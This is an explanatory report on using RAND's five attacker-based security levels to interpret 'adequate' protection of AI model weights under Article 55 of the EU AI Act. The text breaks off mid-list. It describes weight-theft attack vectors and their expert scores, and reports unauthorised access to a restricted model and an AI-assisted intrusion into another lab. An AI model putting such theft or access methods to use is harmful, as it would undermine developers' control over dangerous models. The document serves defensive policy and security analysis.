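# Using attacker-based security levels to judge "adequate" protection of AI model weights under EU law

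## The duty to protect model weights and who it binds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. One of these duties is to give the model an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection, but the Act does not define "adequate".

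In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for AI developers, each corresponding to a class of attacker that the developer's defences should withstand. RAND meant it for companies' security teams and the policymakers who deal with them. The scale is also an obvious candidate for interpreting "adequate", which the EU leaves undefined, because it is easier to judge which attackers a company can keep out than how secure the company is in general.

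### What a thief gets

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output becomes useful. For the most capable models, they fill terabytes of storage. Nearly all the expense of a model goes into finding them. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate.

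Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the cost of training the model. The thief still needs computing power to run it and needs its architecture, the structure that the developer chose before training. RAND considers the architecture a minor obstacle, since an attacker might work it out from the weights. This is also why RAND concentrates on weights rather than the developer's other secrets. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and any of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights are a file of several terabytes, which a company can at least hope to keep in one place.

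As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can filter both, watch for abuse, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once. A stolen copy runs on someone else's machines, where the developer can do none of this. The copy keeps one safeguard, its trained habit of refusing harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that habit away. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite many studies in which researchers removed such safeguards by further training. They expect stolen closed models to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations. Closed models are more capable on average, and a thief has no reputation, customers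 or regulator to worry about. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could pass the stripped model on to others at scale.

The developer also cannot get stolen weights back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a leaked file, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone determined can look for another copy. If an intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself, there is no public copy to delete. Fixing the vulnerability that the attacker used does not stop the stolen copy from working.

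Open-weight models may soon match whatever a thief gains by stealing a closed model. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so theft might only bring the harm forward by some months. This is some reason to worry less about the theft of a model whose abilities are not especially dangerous. It is a much weaker reason when a model can do something new and harmful, because defenders would be using those months to prepare. The argument also assumes that developers will keep publishing weights at each new level of danger, which nobody has promised.

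### The text of the duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk "and the physical infrastructure of the model". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Because the duty includes physical infrastructure, it covers data centres as well as software. The sentence does not mention weights or attackers.

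The Act's preamble gives more detail. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, help courts and authorities interpret the articles but create no duties. *Recital 115*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the dangers a provider should consider: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests that providers could secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through operational security, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access. These measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

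The recital covers more than theft and hacking. It also applies when an employee uploads the weights by mistake or releases them deliberately, and when a user circumvents safety measures. A user who gets a model to answer requests it should refuse can do so without access to the weights. RAND's report is narrower. It deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and leaves out the misuse of legitimate access. RAND's levels therefore cannot define "adequate" protection for everything in the recital.

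Under Recital 115, protection should also cover the entire lifecycle of the model, "if appropriate". A model is worth stealing as soon as its training is finished, which may be months before release, so it matters whether the duty applies before then. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider could therefore argue that the Act does not yet cover an unreleased model. But Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exclusion seems to fit laboratory experiments better than a finished flagship model awaiting launch, but the wording does not settle whether the duty applies before release.

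According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, the obligation applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside another system or product.

### Which models and which companies

The Act identifies "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) using a definition and a number. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical,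 biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence.

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The online compliance summary *EU AI Act* gives the same threshold. The Commission can also designate other models by decision. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows its own figure early.

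Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are established inside or outside the Union, so American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe are bound in the same way as French ones. This reading uses Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act with this year's amendments marked.

The number of companies bound by this duty is uncertain, but two proxies suggest about a dozen, perhaps a few more, most of them large. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. They also name eight AI developers among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither group matches the set of companies the duty binds. A company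 can sign the Code without having a systemic-risk model, because parts of the Code apply to all general-purpose models, and it can publish a framework without selling in the EU.

Some of those firms publish their weights. They have to protect the weights before release, as other firms do, but securing particular copies afterwards no longer has any value, as RAND notes about public models in general.

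### Showing compliance, and the penalty for failing

Article 55(2) gives providers several ways to show that they have met the duty. The most familiar is the Code of Practice, a document of July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these is the one for systemic-risk models. The Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a provider may choose other methods. (It is easy to confuse with another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories and no bearing on the security of weights.)

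A provider may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of EU legislation. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must start by assuming that it complies with a duty to the extent that the standard covers that duty. Following the Code is an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create this presumption.

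A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, which assesses whether the alternative is good enough. The undefined word "adequate" therefore applies here too.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the enforcement powers belong to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. In October 2026, a provider can therefore still lawfully fall short of the duty, but only for models released before 2 August 2025.

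Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, and for a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Help Net Security gives the same ceiling for breaches of the Act's transparency rules, so the maximum fine for breaching the security duty is no lower.

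The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act seems to have left the security duty in Article 55 unchanged. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), took effect on 27 July. Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) describe delays for high-risk AI systems, a different category that covers uses in areas such as employment and education, so reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" can mislead. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts eleven changes and states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, which would include Article 55. Enforcement against model providers began six days after the amendment took effect. Hunton also reports that the Omnibus broadens the AI Office's role in relation to general-purpose models, which suggests closer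 supervision.

### The record of leaks and thefts

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak, and "arguably two", that had put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control. It cites press coverage of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND does not explain "arguably", but it may reflect doubt about whether the Mistral model was a leading one, since the coverage described it as nearing GPT-4's performance. RAND calls both cases leaks, which makes them closer to the recital's "unauthorised releases" than to the foreign espionage that tends to dominate discussion of the subject.

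Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

AI companies have had more breaches this year, but apparently still no confirmed theft of weights. In March a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In April members of a private Discord channel used a contractor's credentials to get into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They seem to have used it mostly to build simple websites. In September, International Business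 Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing.

In the Mythos case, the intruders could use the model but did not copy its weights. The model kept running where its developer could see it, and the developer could end their access by cancelling a password. That would not have stopped them from using a stolen copy of the weights. The case still shows that outsiders reached a closely guarded model on the day it was announced through an unsophisticated operation that used a borrowed login and some leaked information.

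The absence of confirmed thefts is decent evidence that ordinary criminals have not been selling stolen frontier models openly, but it is weak evidence about whether states have stolen any. Leaks become known because somebody posts the file. A spy who copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never notice.

Potential thieves of model weights range from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to Bengio and colleagues, and defending against one is very different from defending against the other. They report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Article 55(1)(d) does not specify which attackers a provider must be able to stop, so its text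 does not settle whether a provider that can stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service has met its duty.

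## How the five security levels are defined

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAND's scale and built it in four steps. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources, listed the ways someone could steal a model's weights, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. Finally, it assigned one security level to each class and listed protective measures for that level.

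Much of this rests on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen of them worked for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and four more had done so in the past. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the information security industry, and two experts on insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by someone with authorised access. So more than half of the interviewees had worked for the kind of company that the EU's duty binds, and they presumably know those companies' systems well. Knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do probably came from a smaller group. RAND warns readers not to assume that every expert supported any particular conclusion.

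### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND calls its classes "operational capacities" and numbers them OC1 to OC5. The table gives the rough upper limits that Nevo and colleagues set for each. "Infrastructure" means the servers and tools that an attacker has ready before the operation begins.

| Class | Title | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
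| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or, for an insider, good access but far fewer resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
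| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The titles are only examples. If a title and the description beneath it seem to conflict, the description counts.

Each class describes an operation, so the same organisation can fall into several classes. A capable hacking group falls into OC2 when it attacks many targets at random and into OC3 when it spends months on one. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations get OC5 resources. Whether an AI company faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends partly on how much a government wants its model, and the company may not know how much that is.

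The budgets cover only the operation, so they understate the resources of state attackers, who can reuse tools they paid for earlier. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that already holds such a flaw can use it again for very little, so $10 million buys more at OC4 than it would for a criminal group starting from nothing.

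The steps between the classes are also uneven. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4, and a hundredfold again to OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and real attackers will fall between them. RAND also assumes that each class can do everything the classes below it can. This assumption allows the levels to form a single scale, but it reduces funding, skill, staff and access to one number.

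### Attack vectors and their scores

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, which covers running code on the company's machines through software flaws, stealing or guessing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Another five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining 18 involve isolated networks and eavesdropping, physical entry, suppliers, and human intelligence (bribing, blackmailing or planting people). Physical entry ranges from hiding a small device in an office to seizing the site by military force.

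Nearly half of the list therefore has little to do with what most people mean by cybersecurity. Excellent software protection does little against a bribed engineer, and RAND stresses that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used, although the evidence was not public. The vast majority met the first condition. Outsiders cannot check the experts' testimony, but it covers only a small number of advanced methods that some states use. Leaving these out for lack of public evidence would have favoured the attackers who are best at keeping secrets.

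The experts then estimated, for each vector, the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds another 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. Nevo and colleagues attached several conditions to these numbers:

- The target is an average technology company with only widely available protection, roughly that of SL1. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the target has that defence.
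- Success means real progress towards the weights. The attacker may still need other methods to finish the theft.
- The estimate combines three questions: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk.

Because of the last condition, a low score can mean that attackers are reluctant to try an attack or that they are unable to carry it out. An armed break-in scores 1 for criminal gangs, although some gangs could surely manage one. If models become more valuable, gangs may become more willing to try, and the score would rise even if their skills stayed the same.

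The scores are less precise than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. After several rounds of comments and some in-person workshops, RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It overruled experts only when they contradicted documented cases, for instance by calling an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

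The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, password cracking, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos are one reason to suspect that some scores are now too low.

### From scores to levels

RAND introduces each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector that the measure blocks.

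In a side-channel attack, for example, a spy works out secrets from signals that a computer gives off by accident, such as radio emissions or sound. Nevo and colleagues score these attacks at 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, at 2 for OC4 and at 3 for OC5. The score first exceeds 1 at OC4, so protection starts at SL4, where the company must guard its weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks. At SL5 the company adds stronger measures, such as noise and time delays that mask the signals. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so measures against it start at SL3.

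This rule involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, because a vector with a 15% chance of success scores 1 and counts as infeasible. That may be reasonable for one attempt, but if ten independent operations each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood, but the scores do not account for them. One argument for the rule is that most thefts require several steps to succeed in a row, which makes the whole operation harder than any single step.

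Under this rule, ten of the 38 attack vectors first require protection at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and only one, military takeover, at SL5. (These counts come from the score table. RAND's text lists eight vectors, not nine, that only OC4 or OC5 attackers could feasibly use, and its summary says about a dozen.) At SL5, a company faces mostly the same attacks as at SL4, but from people who are much better at them. For example, the score for getting into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside, rises from 2 at OC4 to 4 at OC5. The rule doesn't capture this increase because the score was already above 1.

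Most of what distinguishes SL5 from SL4 therefore came from expert judgement. RAND says it adjusted every level in repeated consultations to account for how measures interact and for the need for backups when one fails. It describes the process as engagement with feedback rather than a formula.

### The wording of the five definitions

RAND defines each security level by the operations that a system at that level should withstand:

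- **SL1:** a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" by attackers who execute "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- **SL4:** a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations" of the leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
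- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the very strongest such institutions (OC5).

The first four definitions concern what a system can probably do, while the fifth requires only that someone could plausibly claim it does so, which is a much weaker standard. A company could satisfy the SL5 wording with a good argument that later turned out to be wrong. RAND's caution is understandable, since it considers SL5 out of reach at present and nobody can test a system against a billion-dollar espionage operation. But anyone who reads the scale as five equal steps in certainty will expect too much of SL5.

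A system at SL4 should stop "most" standard operations by leading intelligence services, so it can lose its weights to one such operation and still meet the definition. A successful theft is therefore evidence against a company's claim to SL4, but not proof that the claim is false. The definitions of SL1 and SL3 omit "most", probably by accident. Read literally, SL3 allows fewer exceptions for attacks by criminals than SL4 does for attacks by intelligence services.

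SL3 is unusual because it covers two very different attackers. A crime syndicate has money, skill and tools but starts outside the company, while an insider, such as a senior researcher, may have none of these but already has access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures needed against both, so the "or" in the definition does not mean that stopping one of the two is enough.

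The grouping makes some practical sense. Limits on what employees can do with the weights also hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, and a syndicate can recruit an insider and so gain both advantages. But the grouping also loses some clarity. Where the attackers in OC3 differ in ability, the score for each vector reflects the attacker who is best at it, so the OC3 scores together describe a composite attacker stronger than any one member of the group. A company that has excellent defences against criminal gangs but trusts its staff completely does not reach SL3, and the scale does not record its partial progress.

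SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore have no real protection against its own disgruntled employees.

### What each benchmark adds

For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of the concrete measures it estimates are the minimum for a system at that level. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3. They cover weights during training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and use on another organisation's premises. The table shows some of the measures each level adds.

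| Level | Protection of the weights | Staff, suppliers and testing | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption; access for relevant groups of staff only; a record of who opened the weights | Multifactor login; prompt software updates; basic training; yearly internal reviews | – |
| SL2 | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; stronger encryption; physical security keys for login | External reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; checks on suppliers; funds for responding to incidents | – |
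| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices; access only through software that makes copying harder | An insider threat programme; simulated attacks by an elite outside team; decoys; searches for intruders and hidden devices | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing | Occasional integrity tests for employees; vetting of investors; a team that can find unknown software flaws | Four |
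| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; protection for executives; standards equal to those for Top Secret information | Eight |

Much of SL1 is what a competent small company would do anyway. Such a company may have a one-person security team, and it gets some of the protection by renting space in a large cloud provider's data centre. SL2 requires applying good industry practice thoroughly. For instance, updates must be faster than at SL1, with security fixes made within seven days on personal devices and 21 days on the systems that serve customers.

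At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker will have access or abilities the company did not expect. The main response is to reduce the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to get in. Fewer people can reach the weights, and they do so through an interface that performs only simple tasks. An engineer might be able to run the model but not copy the file that contains the weights.

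SL4 moves the most important protections from software into hardware, because at this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the critical points. For example, hardware can limit how fast data leaves. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy, which gives the company time to notice. Another example is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it, when ordinary encryption no longer does.

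SL5 isolates the weights from the outside world, with a large exception for copies that serve customers, which need some outside connection. For those copies, RAND recommends developing specialised devices that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations.

Each layer is a separate set of defences that should hold if another layer fails. RAND sets four layers at SL4 because states know of many software flaws that vendors do not, and may have techniques years ahead of public knowledge. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%. These figures assume that the layers are independent. An administrator with control over all eight could defeat them together, and an attacker could avoid them entirely by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

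### The level and its benchmark

A level's definition states which attackers must fail. Its benchmark describes what a company does to try to achieve that outcome. People often say "SL3" for both, but a company can meet either one without meeting the other.

A company might carry out every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because it set one up badly. It might also reach SL3 with a shorter or different list of measures, if those keep such gangs out. RAND allows for this. It suggests using a benchmark to see whether a company "consistently falls short" of what experts would expect, rather than reaching similar goals in a slightly different way, and it says the benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

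The scores measure how well attackers would do against a company with roughly SL1 protection, so they are a reason to think that further measures are necessary. They do not measure how well attackers would do once the measures for SL3 or SL4 are in place, so they cannot confirm the experts' opinion that the SL4 benchmark would stop most OC4 operations.

SL1 is supposed to stop amateurs, but Nevo and colleagues give an amateur a score of 3 for social engineering, which means a 40% to 60% chance of success against a company at about SL1. The two are compatible, because tricking an employee is only one step towards the weights and an amateur would probably fail at a later one. Still, RAND also calls SL1 insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers", which suggests less protection than the definition does.

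RAND published lists of measures despite these gaps because it saw a problem with letting each organisation set its own requirements. General security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now do this, having moved away from fixed levels. RAND argues that organisations then reach wildly different ideas of what good security takes. It considers this acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when the wider public would bear the harm. However, a security team working through a fixed list may neglect a danger peculiar to its own company.

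The benchmarks will also go out of date faster than the definitions. RAND expects its AI-specific recommendations to change rapidly. The wording of the definitions can stay the same, but the protection needed to meet them will change as attackers do. If better AI tools let one person with $10,000 do what used to need a team, OC2 operations become more dangerous and SL2 becomes harder to reach. A company that reached SL2 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it.

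RAND has kept the definitions so far. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduced them unchanged and added five "insight security levels" for the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which employees can give away in conversation. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how, so anyone claiming "level 4" now has to say which scale they mean.

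### Where the experts agreed and where they split

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter or looser and others wanting to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, including the strongest states, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

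Some people think SL3 is enough, in which case the benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money. Pessimists think no company can provide the protection SL5 is meant to give. The scores assume a weakly protected company, so they cannot show that SL3 measures would fail. But by those scores, intelligence services have a fair chance of succeeding with several methods that SL3 attackers would rarely manage, such as placing a trained agent among the company's job applicants, which scores 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. Anyone who thinks SL3 is enough therefore has to explain why defences designed for gangs and disgruntled staff would also catch a professional spy. The pessimists cannot prove their case either, because the operations they think no defence can stop mostly stay secret.

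The scores for individual attacks showed the same pattern. Experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on spying, physical entry and attacks through suppliers. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

Some of the sharpest disputes were about measures that interfere with work. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless drastically fewer people have access to them, perhaps a few dozen at most. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's partial solution is better interfaces, which let many researchers use a model while very few can access the weights file. Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system. Supporters considered the limits extremely useful and thought legitimate users would barely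 notice them, while critics said they were ineffective and would cause those users serious trouble.

The experts overwhelmingly supported two recommendations, sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing. Without sound basic infrastructure, a security team cannot see what is happening on its own network. The experts considered confidential computing feasible soon, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. They agreed less about which measures contribute most to security than about which belong on the lists, so a company that can afford only half of a benchmark's measures cannot rely on expert consensus to choose them.

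RAND suspects that its estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list built from known cases will miss some methods. RAND also assumes that the spy is foreign and must work in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use force or legal pressure against it would find its weights much harder to protect than the scores suggest.

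## What "adequate" means in EU security law

RAND's scale grades systems by the attacks they can withstand. Whether EU law requires a particular grade depends on the meaning of "adequate" in Article 55(1)(d), which no court appears to have ruled on yet. For now, any interpretation is a prediction of what officials and judges will do, and the best evidence is how EU law handles similar words elsewhere.

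In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a judgment on data security, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a term in EU legislation normally has one meaning across the Union unless the legislation refers to national law. Judges work out that meaning from the provision's wording, purpose and context, and engineers' usage does not bind them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, start from the same principle and warn that legal terms need not match technical ones. RAND's vocabulary may help a judge, but it has no legal authority of its own.

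### The word and its surroundings

A provider would have a weak argument if it claimed that Article 55 requires less than other EU security laws because it says "adequate" instead of the usual "appropriate". In everyday English, "adequate" can suggest barely sufficient, while "appropriate" sounds more neutral. But Recital 115 of the AI Act uses both words, referring to an "adequate" level of protection and then to controls "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks, with no sign that they set different standards. All official language versions of an EU law also have equal force, so a contrast between two English words is weak evidence of a difference in meaning unless the other versions share it.

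The recital's reference to circumstances and risks is more useful because it makes adequacy depend on both. Safeguards that are adequate for one model could be inadequate for a more dangerous one, or for the same model a year later. Recitals are not legally binding, but Nolte and colleagues observe that the Court has treated them as highly authoritative.

The recital does not specify whose risk counts, but Article 55 is about systemic risk, so harm to the public has to count. If only the company's own losses counted, the company could decide how much protection was worth buying. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 supports counting harm to the public. As Nolte and colleagues explain, it defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems, their users and other people affected by cyberthreats. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, which fits the accidental leaks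 that Recital 115 mentions.

The closest comparison within the AI Act is Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Scholars disagree on whether it covers theft of model weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads it as a rule about how a deployed system behaves when someone interferes with it, not about theft of the model, but Nolte and colleagues list weight theft among the threats it covers. The wording favours the narrower reading, because Article 15(5) deals with attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and copying the weights leaves the original system working as before.

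Even if Article 15 covered theft, it would not specify how much protection is enough. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for example, relies on developers of hiring tools to state which cybersecurity indicators they chose and which thresholds on those indicators would show an appropriate level.

### Risk, cost and the neighbouring laws

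Three other EU laws contain similar duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations that provide important services, such as energy and healthcare. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from software to connected devices. It will apply in full from December 2027, according to *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026). The table compares these laws' main security clauses with the AI Act's.

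| Provision | Standard | Names risk | Names state of the art | Names cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Level of security appropriate to the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 21 | Appropriate and proportionate measures, giving a level of security appropriate to the risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, general requirement in Annex I | Appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks | Yes | No | No |
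| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Adequate level of cybersecurity protection | Only in Recital 115 | No | No |

The GDPR clause is the most detailed about risk, which it divides into likelihood and severity. It also lists the nature, scope, context and purposes of the data processing, and gives examples of suitable measures, including encryption and regular testing. NIS2 adds the organisation's size and its exposure to risk. Schmitz (2022) points out in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that NIS2's predecessor, the 2016 NIS Directive, had a recital against disproportionate financial and administrative burdens.

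Cost is the most striking omission from Article 55(1)(d), because the highest security levels are so expensive. There is a case for taking the omission seriously, since the drafters could have copied the reference to cost from the GDPR or NIS2 but did not. A plausible reason for the difference is that Article 55 binds only a few companies, most of them large, whereas the GDPR binds almost every organisation in Europe, including village sports clubs, and would ruin many of them if it ignored cost. Much of the harm from a theft of model weights would also fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

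The opposing case rests on proportionality, the general principle that a burden must not be excessive for its aim. The Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, relied on this principle in the *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* case. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports his view that a court should balance the interests of the people whose data is at stake against the "economic interests and technological capacity" of the organisation holding it. His opinion does not bind the Court, and he was interpreting a law that mentions cost. But proportionality applies throughout EU law, so it binds the AI Office whether or not a clause mentions cost, and the "relevant circumstances" in Recital 115 are broad enough to include cost.

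Cost therefore probably counts under Article 55, but with less weight than under the GDPR. A provider could object that a measure is very expensive and adds little protection. But it could not cite any text that ranks cost equally with risk, and it would struggle to justify leaving a serious danger unaddressed because the remedy is expensive.

The cost of a measure is also different from a company's ability to pay for it. Schmitz argues that an operator's own finances are not the first consideration, even under laws that name cost, although high costs can justify doing less than the best. On that view, a small provider with a dangerous model could not defend weak security simply by showing that it had little money.

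### "State of the art" as a legal notion

Article 55(1)(d) also does not mention the state of the art, and this may matter more than its omission of cost. In the GDPR, the phrase obliges organisations to keep up as protection improves, but limits their obligation to protection that already exists. *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system* (Porcedda, 2024) quotes the Advocate General, who described the state of the art as the solutions that science and technology offer at the time, taking implementation costs into account.

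EU law does not define the phrase for computer security. Schmitz suggests borrowing a distinction from the German Constitutional Court, which had to decide in 1978 how advanced the safety of a nuclear plant had to be. Its *Kalkar* decision arranged technology in three tiers:

- **Generally accepted rules of technology** are methods that have proved themselves in practice and that most experts accept. They need not be the best available.
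- **The state of the art** is more demanding. It covers the most effective methods that are available, even if most practitioners have not adopted them yet.
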